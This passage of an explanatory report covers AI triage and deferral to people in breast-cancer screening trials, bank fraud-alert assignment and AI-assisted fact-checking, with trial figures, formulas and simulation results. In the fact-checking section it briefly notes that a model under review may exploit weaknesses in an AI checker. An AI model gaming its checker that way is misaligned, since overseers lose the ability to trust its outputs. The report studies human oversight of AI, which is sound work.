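Nearly all the cancers in MASAI had high AI scores, according to Lång and colleagues' breakdown of roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 scans an hour, a radiologist would need about 100 hours to find one cancer in the lowest group. A health service might reasonably spend that time on something else.

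Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, tested this option in a trial published in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports the results. The trial assessed scans from 31,301 women using both ordinary double reading and an AI strategy. In the AI strategy, the AI system Transpara classified scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Radiologists therefore did not read 19,917 of the scans, and the number of readings fell from 62,602 to 22,768, or by 63.6%.

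| | AI strategy | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Recall rate | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers but also recalled 15% more women, exceeding the researchers' 5% limit on the relative rise in recalls. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, both wrongly describe the recall rate as having met this criterion. Bahl also notes that recalls can lead to anxiety, more imaging and sometimes a biopsy of something harmless. About 220 more women had to come back, and roughly 190 of them did not have cancer.

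The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of these, only the AI strategy found 54, and only double reading found 24. Of those 24, 11 were on scans that the AI had declared normal and 13 were on scans that two radiologists had read with the AI's help.

The gain in cancers found came from the AI's help with the third of scans that radiologists still read, and a programme could use that help while having radiologists read the rest too. Leaving scans unread should therefore be judged separately. It saved 39,834 readings and missed up to 11 cancers, or at most one for about every 3,600 readings saved. If one radiologist instead of two read the low-scoring scans, as in Sweden, a programme would keep about half of the saving and probably find some of the 11 cancers.

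#### Nine of the eleven

Just over half of the Córdoba women had an ordinary mammogram, and the others had tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and builds a picture in slices. Nine of the 11 cancers on unread scans were in women who had tomosynthesis.

The AI cleared 62.1% of the mammograms, or about 10,800. Two of these contained a known cancer, about 0.2 per 1,000, which is the same rate as in Sweden. It also cleared 65.5% of the tomosynthesis scans, or about 9,100. Nine of these contained a known cancer, about 1.0 per 1,000.

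The numbers are small, and double reading may have exposed more of the AI's misses because tomosynthesis can reveal subtle tumours that an ordinary mammogram hides. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that a threshold that is safe for one kind of scan is as safe for the other. The AI strategy also brought no clear gain in detection with tomosynthesis to make up for the misses.

Researchers know about these 11 cancers only because two radiologists had also read the scans. The count excludes any cancers that both strategies missed. Researchers also could not compare interval cancers between the strategies, because every woman had both kinds of assessment.

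If a scan goes unread, a woman's symptoms may also go unconsidered. In the Swedish breakdown, radiologists recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because they had reported a symptom such as a lump. Software that scores only the image would miss these reports, so a programme that leaves scans unread would need another way to pick them up.

### Scans saved and minutes saved

Measuring workload by the number of readings assumes that every scan takes equal work. If the AI removes the scans that are quick to read, the radiologist's reading time falls proportionally less than the number of readings.

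PRAIM provides the best data on reading times. Radiologists using the AI software spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans without a tag and 99 seconds on scans the AI rated highly suspicious. The means were higher, at 39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for all the others, because a few scans took much longer.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, and describe the result as a 56.7% reduction in workload. That is the share of scans that would have gone unread, and the saving in reading time would be smaller. For every 100 scans, radiologists spent about 2,210 seconds on the 56.7 tagged normal and 2,900 seconds on the other 43.3, so leaving the scans tagged normal unread would save about 43% of their reading time.

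That is still a large saving, and the true saving may be larger. The radiologists knew which scans the AI had tagged as normal and may have hurried through them as a result. In a programme without AI, the same scans could take longer to read, so removing them would save more time. The researchers couldn't check this because they couldn't measure reading times in the group without AI.

In the same calculation, AI reduced the share of scans going to a consensus conference by 19%, much less than it reduced reading. Most scans that reach a conference are ones the AI would never have removed, and each conference takes up at least three radiologists.

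The other studies rely on assumptions about reading speed. Lång and colleagues estimated that the AI had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work in the first part of MASAI, assuming that radiologists read 50 scans an hour in both groups. But nearly all the readings it removed were second readings of scans that were not high-risk. If those are faster than average, as the German reading times suggest, the true saving is smaller.

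The scans left for radiologists in Verboom's simulation may be harder to read as well as fewer. The AI was more often uncertain about scans of younger women with dense breasts, whose tissue can hide a tumour. Verboom told RSNA that showing how much reading time the method saves would take further research, ideally a trial.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service, estimates that replacing the second reader with AI would have cut reading time by 32%. The saving is well short of half, even though AI replaces one of the two readers, probably partly because settling disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist takes time.

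AI saves radiologists time by reducing the number of readings they do. Showing them the AI's output doesn't seem to make them faster. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from Europe's breast-imaging society, cites a test in which radiologists averaged nearly two and a half minutes a scan, and the averages with and without AI were within three seconds of each other.

The AI strategy in Córdoba would probably save radiologists considerable time even after accounting for the extra recalls. It removed 39,834 readings, which would have taken about 430 hours at the German average of 39 seconds each. It also recalled about 220 more women, but each extra recall would have to take nearly two hours of a radiologist's time to cancel the saving. Counting readings does not measure the burden on the women recalled.

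### Attention when cancers are less rare, or rarer

Removing low-risk scans means that cancer is more common in the scans radiologists read. In Córdoba, about 21 of every 1,000 scans that reached a radiologist under the AI strategy contained a known cancer, compared with eight per 1,000 overall. The rare-target effect suggests that this should make radiologists better at finding cancers.

The improvement may be modest, because 2% is still low compared with the laboratory experiments. The change was larger at the top of the Swedish scale, where 7% of scans with a score of 10 contained a cancer that radiologists found. Among the riskiest 1% of all scans, 28% did.

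In Sweden, by contrast, the single readers found only one cancer per 1,000 scans among those scoring 1 to 9, about a fifth of the usual rate, and no second radiologist checked their work. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly because they expected that knowing a scan was low-risk would reduce false alarms and knowing it was high-risk would reduce missed cancers. The overall results are consistent with that expectation, but they cannot show whether single readers missed cancers they would otherwise have caught.

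Results from PRAIM hint that a reassuring label makes radiologists less watchful. Among scans that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI-supported group found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans (0.13 per 1,000), while those in the group without AI support found 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000). The counts are small and radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, so the comparison proves little. But it is consistent with automation bias, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that such labels may reduce needless recalls by exploiting that bias.

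If the label does have this effect, a radiologist who spends 16 seconds on a scan already labelled normal is a weaker safeguard than one who reads it without the label. Hiding the label would make the check more independent, but it would also slow the reading.

The danger is greater when the AI is wrong about an important scan, as when radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment accepted wrong ratings. PRAIM's safety net avoids part of this risk by alerting radiologists only after they have decided. Radiologists in MASAI saw the score from the start, so a low score on a cancer made the radiologist less suspicious, and no second radiologist read the scan.

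### Who answers for an unread scan

In MASAI, a radiologist made every final decision. Lång and colleagues describe this as a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, and contrast it with the legal and ethical uncertainty of letting AI read alone. The Córdoba researchers also called for work on the legal, safety and ethical issues of leaving scans unread. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR might also apply when no radiologist reads a scan, since no person takes part in the decision to send the woman home.

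When a radiologist misses a cancer, a hospital can ask another to judge from the scan whether a competent reader should have seen it. If nobody read the scan, responsibility shifts to whoever chose the threshold, who accepted in advance that some cancers would fall below it. At the Córdoba rate, a programme could expect about 55 of every 100,000 unread scans to contain cancers that double reading would have found. Leaving those scans unread may be defensible, even wise, if radiologists use the freed time to find more cancers elsewhere, but the programme would have to defend the threshold itself because no individual reader made the mistake.

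A screening programme would also have to notice if the AI got worse. Random checks, which would expose careless insurance denials, work badly here because missed cancers are so rare. A radiologist who read 1,000 of Córdoba's unread scans would probably find no cancer. Interval cancers give a better measure, but the full count takes up to two years.

Software and equipment can change much faster than that. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM, including three updates to the AI models. When researchers installed Google's system at 12 NHS sites, they found that the scans there differed enough from the earlier data to require new thresholds. A programme could track the share of scans at each score each day. A sudden rise in low scores would show that something had changed, but not whether the AI had started to miss cancers.

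#### What women accept

Only 127 of the first 80,160 women who came for screening in the MASAI trial opted out, or about 0.2%. This low rate is reassuring for AI-supported reading, but women had to take the initiative to refuse, and at least one radiologist read every scan. In the Córdoba trial, two radiologists also read each woman's scan in the ordinary way. No participant in either trial had to rely on the AI alone, so neither is a good guide to whether women would accept that.

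Verboom says that several studies have found positive attitudes to AI in screening, but that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Under her method, the AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions. She suggests that it may be more acceptable for radiologists to review those scans as well, which would add few readings because recalls are rare. This extra review would not cover the women whom the AI alone clears, who would not learn of a missed cancer until they fell ill.

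People's answers may depend on the alternative. A woman who prefers two radiologists to an AI might still choose the AI over a long wait for her result or less frequent screening caused by staff shortages. A programme that left low-risk scans unread could offer a radiologist's reading to anyone who asked. If as few women asked as opted out in Sweden, this would add almost no work for radiologists. If most asked, it would use up much of the reading time saved, and the programme would have good reason to keep having one radiologist read every scan.

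## Bank fraud alerts and analysts with limited time

Banks and online shops use models to flag the payments and applications most likely to be fraudulent, and a small team of analysts checks them under time pressure. Analysts often have to review a suspicious payment within an hour, whereas a mammogram can wait a few days for a radiologist. Researchers have looked for better ways to assign cases to each analyst, mostly in tests with simulated analysts.

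### The alert queue

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe how a large online merchant reviewed purchases for fraud in 2019. A model scored each purchase from 0 to 1,000 for its risk of fraud. The merchant automatically approved purchases scoring under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those scoring from about 617 up (3.2%). Analysts reviewed those in between, along with some that the merchant's own rules flagged. For each purchase, they could see the items, the addresses, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history. They approved the purchase, rejected it or escalated it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer.

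Instant payments leave analysts less time to review alerts. Transfers on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, settle in seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims in 2025. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night. In the paper's simulation, the transfer goes through if no analyst has decided by then.

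Most alerts tend to be false because fraud is so rare. On Pix, about 56 payments in a million lead to an accepted fraud claim. Even if a model caught all 56 and wrongly flagged only one in every thousand honest payments, about 95% of its alerts would be false.

Measured false-alert rates vary widely, and neither of the two given here is a safe figure for banks in general. At the merchant, 85% of the purchases in the review band were legitimate. The much more recent *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) covers a live system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The share of useful alerts rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89% in the new system's first month, so fewer than 11% were false. But this was one institution with three analysts and 302 alerts a month, or about five per analyst per working day. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*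 (2026) still describes high alert volumes and many false positives as normal in money-laundering monitoring.

### Learning to defer

The merchant sent analysts the purchases with middling scores because the model's predictions were least certain for them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) object that such a rule ignores the abilities of the person who receives the case. In their example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should decide those cases despite its low confidence. They propose learning to defer, in which developers train the model and the rule for passing cases on together, to reduce the errors of the whole system.

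Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the objective in a general form. With slightly simplified notation, it is to minimise:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) × cost of the model's answer h(x) + r(x) × cost of the analyst's answer m ]

Here x is the information the model has about a case, and h is the model. The deferral rule r equals 1 if the case goes to the analyst and 0 if the model keeps it. E is the average over all cases. The loss for each case is that of whoever decided it, and training adjusts h and r together to minimize the average loss. The analyst's loss can include time as well as mistakes.

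If the analyst's cost were the same for every case, the best rule would be an ordinary confidence threshold. An older approach, rejection learning, assumes exactly that. Learning to defer replaces the constant with the analyst's actual record. When all mistakes cost the same, the best rule is to defer if:

probability that the analyst is right, given x ≥ probability that the model is right, given x

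So if the model has a 60% chance of being right about a payment and analysts get only 55% of such payments right, the payment should stay with the model. If the model has a 90% chance of being right but analysts get 95% of such payments right, it should go to an analyst. CoDoC makes a similar comparison in breast screening, but for bands of scores.

This objective is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra answer the model can give, which in fraud detection would make the options "fraud", "legitimate" and "defer". The training loss rewards putting weight on the right answer, and also on "defer" whenever the analyst got the case right. Suppose a payment has a 70% chance of being fraud and the analyst has an 80% chance of judging it correctly. The ideal weights are proportional to 70 for "fraud", 30 for "legitimate" and 80 for "defer", or 39%, 17% and 44%.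 "Defer" has the most weight, so the payment goes to the analyst. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the model that minimises this loss also follows the best deferral rule.

Joint training helps most when the model is too simple, or has too little data, to do well on every case. For example, fraud may look so different in two groups of customers that a simple model can learn either pattern but not both. If analysts are nearly perfect on the larger group, training the model alone still fits it to both groups, and it may do badly on each. A model trained jointly can learn the smaller group's pattern and leave the larger group to the analysts.

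#### Objections from a fraud-detection company

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that this specialisation causes problems in practice. A model that has learned to ignore the cases it passes on can't give analysts a useful score for them. If several analysts are off sick, the model must also decide cases it never learned to handle. The lead researcher and two of the others worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

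The method also needs the analyst's verdict on every case in the training data. In practice, analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, and those are the difficult ones, so nobody knows how they would have judged the rest. And because the method assigns each case separately, it sends every case to one analyst if that analyst is better than the model and all their colleagues.

### When one mistake costs more than another

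Many of the same researchers tried to address these objections with a system called DeCCaF, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). They train the model and the deferral system separately, which gives up the joint training that defined the original method but keeps the model usable on every case.

They tested it on applications to open a bank account. Approving a fraudulent application costs the bank money, while rejecting an honest one may leave a person without an account. If λ is the cost of a wrongful rejection divided by the cost of a missed fraud, then:

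average cost = (missed frauds + λ × honest applicants rejected) ÷ number of applications

Their main value for λ is 0.057, which makes one missed fraud as bad as about 18 wrongful rejections. If an application has probability p of being fraudulent, approving it has an expected loss of p and rejecting it has an expected loss of λ(1 − p). Rejection has the lower expected loss once p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), or about 5.4%, so the bank would reject an applicant who was 94% likely to be honest.

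Online shopping has different costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price, and a wrongly blocked purchase as a loss of 0.8 times the price, to allow for lost sales and customers. On those figures, a missed fraud is less than four times as costly as a wrongly blocked purchase, so a shop should tolerate more suspicion before it blocks a customer.

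Neither ratio measures the harm to the person turned away. Alves and colleagues derived theirs from a target of wrongly rejecting 5% of honest applicants. A bank that gave more weight to those applicants would need a higher λ, and its analysts would then approve some applications they now reject.

### Which alerts an analyst should get

When analysts have plenty of time, they should take every alert on which they would do better than the model. When time is short, they should take the alerts on which they would do better by the largest amount. Suppose an analyst has time for only one of these three:

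| Alert | Expected loss if the model decides | Expected loss if the analyst decides | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The analyst should get alert 2, for a total loss of 40 + 5 + 10 = 55. Sorting the queue by the model's expected loss would put alert 1 first, and giving the analyst that alert would bring the total to 25 + 30 + 10 = 65. The analyst reduces the loss more on alert 2, which is hard only for the model, than on alert 1, which is hard for both.

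When there is more than one analyst, the choice of who reviews one alert affects who is free to review the next. Say Ana and Ben each have time for one alert. For a card payment, the expected loss is 5 if Ana reviews it and 6 if Ben does. For a bank transfer, it is 5 with Ana and 30 with Ben. A system that assigned the card payment first would give it to Ana and leave the transfer to Ben, for a total expected loss of 35. Giving Ben the card payment and Ana the transfer reduces the total to 11.

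DeCCaF avoids this trap by assigning a whole batch of alerts at once, such as a day's work:

1. A classifier estimates how likely each alert is to be fraud.
2. Another model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each alert correctly. It learns from past decisions by the whole team, with the analyst's identity as one of its inputs, so it needs only one analyst's verdict per past alert.
3. A solver, a program that searches for the best combination under fixed limits, assigns the alerts.

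If P(i, j) is the estimated probability that decision-maker j gets alert i right, and A(i, j) is 1 when alert i goes to j and 0 otherwise, the solver looks for the assignment that maximises:

the sum of P(i, j) × A(i, j) over all alerts and decision-makers

Each alert must go to either the classifier or one analyst, and each analyst's capacity sets how many alerts they receive. Training has already accounted for unequal costs by giving more weight to cases where a mistake is expensive. The bank can update capacities every day without retraining, so it can adjust for holidays and sick leave. On the researchers' computer, running the solver for longer than a minute did not significantly improve the results.

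### Tests on simulated analysts

The tests of this method used only simulated analysts. Training and testing it properly would require many decisions by named analysts, and no public dataset of fraud decisions contains them. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) therefore created 50 synthetic fraud analysts and simulated their decisions on synthetic account applications modelled on real ones. A formula gives each analyst a chance of error that depends on the details of the application and the model's score. Some analysts rely heavily on the score, some use only a few details, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

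The dataset has 300 test scenarios that vary the batch size, the share of cases that people can review, the number of absent analysts and the mix of analysts. The researchers compared assigning alerts to analysts at random until their time ran out with assigning them based on predictions of each analyst's errors.

In mixed teams, random assignment worked better than matching cases to analysts. In one typical scenario, the error cost was 918 for the model alone, 753 with random assignment and 780 with each of two versions of matching. Matching with a solver did better than random assignment only when the whole team consisted of one of the more predictable types of analyst. The researchers suspect that the records contained too few frauds to show what each analyst was good at. An elaborate assignment system can therefore do worse than random assignment if its estimates of analysts' skill are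 poor.

DeCCaF did better in the 2024 tests, which used new teams of nine simulated analysts. These are its results in one of six scenarios, with λ at 0.057 and the lower of two alert rates:

| How the alerts are decided | Cost per 100 alerts (one missed fraud = 1) |
|---|---|
| Reject every alert | 4.79 |
| The model decides every alert | 4.58 |
| Random assignment to analysts and the model | 4.0 |
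| An earlier deferral method, adapted to respect capacity | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. Averaging their results across the six scenarios gives a reduction of about 9% compared with the earlier deferral method and 13% compared with random assignment. DeCCaF was clearly better than the other methods in five scenarios. In the remaining scenario, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 test runs, which could be due to chance.

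The simulation builds in some of the benefit of human review, because the researchers designed each analyst to do better, on average, than rejecting every alert. The simulated analysts' errors also follow a formula, which another model can learn more easily than the habits of real people, such as the loan officers in Zhejiang, who made worse decisions late on Fridays.

The tests also provide little evidence about how much work a bank could save, because in each one the analysts had to take about nine-tenths of the alerts and the model the rest. The 8.4% therefore comes from changing who gets which alert, with the amount of human work held fixed.

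A bank that adopted such a system would also need to change how it appraises staff, because the best analyst might receive the hardest alerts and end up with the worst error rate. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen alerts and comparing analysts on those. The bank could also use the results to track whose skills had changed.

### What real analysts do with scores and explanations

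Two experiments have tested real fraud analysts, but both used the same three people, who reviewed past purchases from the same merchant. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021), and Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it under more realistic conditions. The analysts judged some purchases from the transaction details alone, then others with the model's score added, and then others with both the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six details that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

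| What analysts saw | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% correct, 60 seconds | 76.6% correct, 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 51.0% correct, 45 seconds | 82.2% correct, 51 seconds |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% correct, 43–50 seconds | 81–83% correct, 58–67 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. One likely reason is that half the purchases in the first experiment were fraudulent, while the analysts were used to approving most of what they saw. The second experiment kept the real share of fraud, 15%. It also used more purchases and let analysts escalate a case, as they would at work.

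Accuracy is a misleading measure here. In the second experiment, approving every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were, but would have caught no fraud. The analysts caught about half of the fraud with or without the score. The score did reduce wrongful rejections, from 18.7% to 12% of legitimate purchases. But missed fraud accounts for most of the merchant's losses, so the share of revenue lost to mistakes fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, and that difference could be due to chance.

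Much of the time saved came from a drop in escalations, from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each escalation to cover the senior analyst's work. If the average times include those ten minutes, as the paper's description implies, the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase, and the analysts' own reading time fell by only about six seconds. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because the analysts always saw the details-only purchases first.

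Explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. The analysts performed about as well with lists of irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address, as they did with real explanations. Yet real explanations made them feel better informed. With one type, they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the score.

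This is a reason for caution about the money-mule system. Its three analysts said that explanations written by a language model reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts and drew their attention to warning signs they didn't normally monitor. A written account may well be more useful than a list of six factors, but the merchant's analysts also liked their explanations. A bank would have to time the work and check the decisions to find out whether the written explanations help.

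### Outcomes that nobody learns

To train any of these systems, a bank needs to know whether past decisions were right. If it approves a fraudulent payment, the victim usually complains, perhaps weeks later, but if it blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the customer was honest. Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer doesn't solve this problem, because it needs the true outcome to judge the analysts. An analyst who blocks far too many payments could look faultless in the bank's records. The simulations avoid the problem because they include the true outcome of every application.

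Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes random audits. Analysts examine a random sample of cases from every part of the score range, including cases that the model would otherwise decide alone. The bank lets the model approve or block a range of scores automatically only if:

upper estimate of the audited error rate + allowed change per period × average age of the evidence ≤ the bank's limit

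Suppose the limit on the error rate is 1%, the bank assumes the error rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a week, and its evidence is five weeks old on average. The rate may have risen by 0.5 points since then, so the audits must show with high confidence that it was no more than 0.5%. Deng proves that some assumption about the pace of change is unavoidable, because past outcomes alone can't rule out that fraudsters changed their methods yesterday.

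The audits take up analysts' time that automation was supposed to save. Deng simulated them on three public datasets, assuming that error rates did not change. On one set of cryptocurrency records, the model could decide 81.3% of cases, which should have left analysts with 18.7%, but the audits raised their share to 43.1%. Auditing fewer cases would delay the evidence needed to automate anything, while auditing more would eventually add more work than it removed.

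Audits also have to be accurate. Deng's method assumes the audit's result is correct, but the merchant's analysts missed about half of the fraud they reviewed. Reliably auditing a blocked payment might require contacting the customer, which takes much longer than an ordinary review.

### Queues and the cost of waiting

Alves and colleagues set each analyst's capacity as a number of alerts per batch, which leaves out when the alerts arrive. That timing can matter more than the total. In one comparison by Zeimarani and colleagues, 52% of the alerts expired before an analyst reached them. Scheduling the same number of working hours to match when alerts arrived reduced this to 2%. These figures come from a simulation, PixSim, though its creators fitted it to the Brazilian central bank's data. At a bank with the first schedule, managers could say that they sent every suspicious payment to an analyst,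 even though more than half of those payments went through without review.

Sending one alert to an analyst also makes later ones wait longer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a paper from October 2026, work out how a deferral rule should allow for this. In their model, questions arrive one at a time, a language model answers each with some level of confidence, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for experts. The best rule is to defer if:

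cost of an error × probability that the model is wrong > cost of a review + expected cost of the extra waiting it causes

The right-hand side grows with the queue, so the model should answer more questions itself when the experts are busy. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. If no more questions were due to arrive, the rule would defer answers with less than a 69% chance of being right when the queue was empty, but only those with less than a 35% chance when four questions were already waiting. The cut-offs are lower when more questions are due to arrive, because those questions would have to wait too.

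Saketos and colleagues tested this on mathematics and medical questions, not on fraud, and assumed that the experts were always right. When experts were slow enough for a queue to form, methods that accounted for its length generally did much better than methods that ignored it. But in PixSim's payment results, a fixed rule that blocked the riskiest payments outright did better with a full team than a rule that responded to the queue. This advantage disappeared when the team was halved. A bank with enough analysts may therefore gain little from the more complicated rule.

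The system in the October paper also has to learn how reliable the language model is, but it gets feedback only on questions it defers to an expert. If a few early results make the model look better than it is, the system stops deferring that kind of question and gets no more feedback that could correct the error. The remedy is to assume that the model is less reliable than the results suggest, and to relax that assumption as more reviews come in. This sends more questions to the experts at first.

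Trusting the model's own confidence from the start was sometimes far worse. On the medical questions, when one language model gave the same answer every time it was asked, that answer was right only 79% of the time. A system that relied on such agreement without checking it had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method.

A bank could make the same mistake with payments it blocks automatically. If no analyst ever looks at them, the bank's records won't show that some of the customers were honest. Sending a few of these payments to an analyst would take review time and delay other alerts, so a bank is most likely to stop doing it when its analysts are busiest.

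## Fact-checkers given the answers an AI is unsure about

Most tests of deferral in banking used simulated analysts. AI developers have tested it on hundreds of real people, because they also rely on human judgements to train, evaluate and monitor their models. If the people who rate answers can't tell correct ones from plausible but wrong ones, training will reward answers for being plausible. Telling them apart also tends to get harder with each generation of models, as the answers get longer and more technical.

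A developer can use a second AI to check a model's answers, and that AI is often more accurate than the people the developer can hire. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, still want people involved, partly because an AI checker may have weaknesses that the model under review can exploit. They call the attempt to strengthen human checking with AI "amplified oversight". As in a hospital, the developer must decide which items a person should see and what to show them.

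### One sentence in seven

Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, studied fact-checking using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to work in steps:

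1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects relevant quotations, copied word for word.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on every sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

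The human checkers were 475 crowd workers, people who do paid tasks online, with no special training in fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI 87.7%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide every sentence on which its confidence was above 0.62, and used the crowd's majority vote for the other 280. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%, which accounts for the whole gain:

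gain over the AI = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

= 280 ÷ 1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%)

= 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points

That is about 30 more correct verdicts. The crowd also found these sentences harder than the rest, but its accuracy fell much less than the AI's.

The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, although a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone. A bigger limitation is that about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where it was confident, which no one reviewed. Even a perfect reviewer of the 280 deferred sentences would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%.

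### Evidence without a verdict

By the time a sentence reaches a person, the AI has already searched the web and written up its reasoning. Showing people this work could easily have made them less accurate, because the AI did worse than people on these sentences, though hiding it seems wasteful.

Jain and colleagues tested ten arrangements, each on a separate group of about 72 crowd workers. One group worked unaided. A second saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results plus the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw combinations of the AI's evidence and reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw a short debate, with two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts.

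Only the group with search results and quotations did significantly better overall than the unaided group. These are the average scores of individuals on the 280 sentences, with the AI's full write-up for comparison:

| What people saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
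| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

(The 45% is worked out from the other two figures in its row.)

People who saw the full write-up did best when the AI was right and very badly when it was wrong, so overall they did only slightly better than the unaided group. Adding the AI's confidence to the write-up didn't prevent this, and people who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also over-relied on them. Showing a verdict alone led to a smaller drop in performance, which could be due to chance. All the groups with AI help had read warnings that it could be misleading.

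Quotations may be safer because they can be sound even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The reader still has to reach a verdict. Search results alone and the debate made no clear difference, and people may have ignored them. The debate was twice as long as the next longest kind of help.

The researchers offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Those who saw the full write-up still followed it when it was wrong.

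Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence arrangement with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined system was right on 91.3%, clearly better than either the AI or the crowd alone.

People made about 15 ratings an hour, so five or six ratings for each of 280 sentences comes to more than 100 hours of work. The system got about 70 more sentences right than the AI alone, so each extra correct verdict took roughly an hour and a half of paid time. People also worked more slowly with every form of AI help than without it.

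### What changed with practice

Some of the two-point gap between 89.3% and 91.3% may be due to practice rather than the evidence. The unaided ratings came from the first round, but the repeat was open to anyone from the earlier rounds, so many of its participants had already practised.

A later round gave a fairer comparison, because all its groups came from the same, more practised pool. Working unaided, individuals were now right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The combined system scored 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw evidence. (This round collected fewer than four ratings per sentence, which probably weakened the majority votes.)

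The full write-up with its verdict and confidence now made individuals less accurate. On the 280 sentences, those who saw it were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those working unaided.

Perhaps beginners benefit from being given the right quotation, while people who have learned to find it don't need the help but can still be misled by a verdict. If so, an employer who tests an AI assistant on new staff should test it on them again a year later. Deferral kept its value better than assistance did, since practised people still did better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

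### Telling the reviewer that the AI has deferred

A reviewer could also be told only that the AI was unsure. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this on photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal, which can be hard when the animal is a speck on the horizon.

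Each of 198 people judged 80 pictures that an AI had deferred. The researchers had picked the pictures so that the AI's guess was right on exactly half. Every person saw some pictures with no message, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's guess, and some with both.

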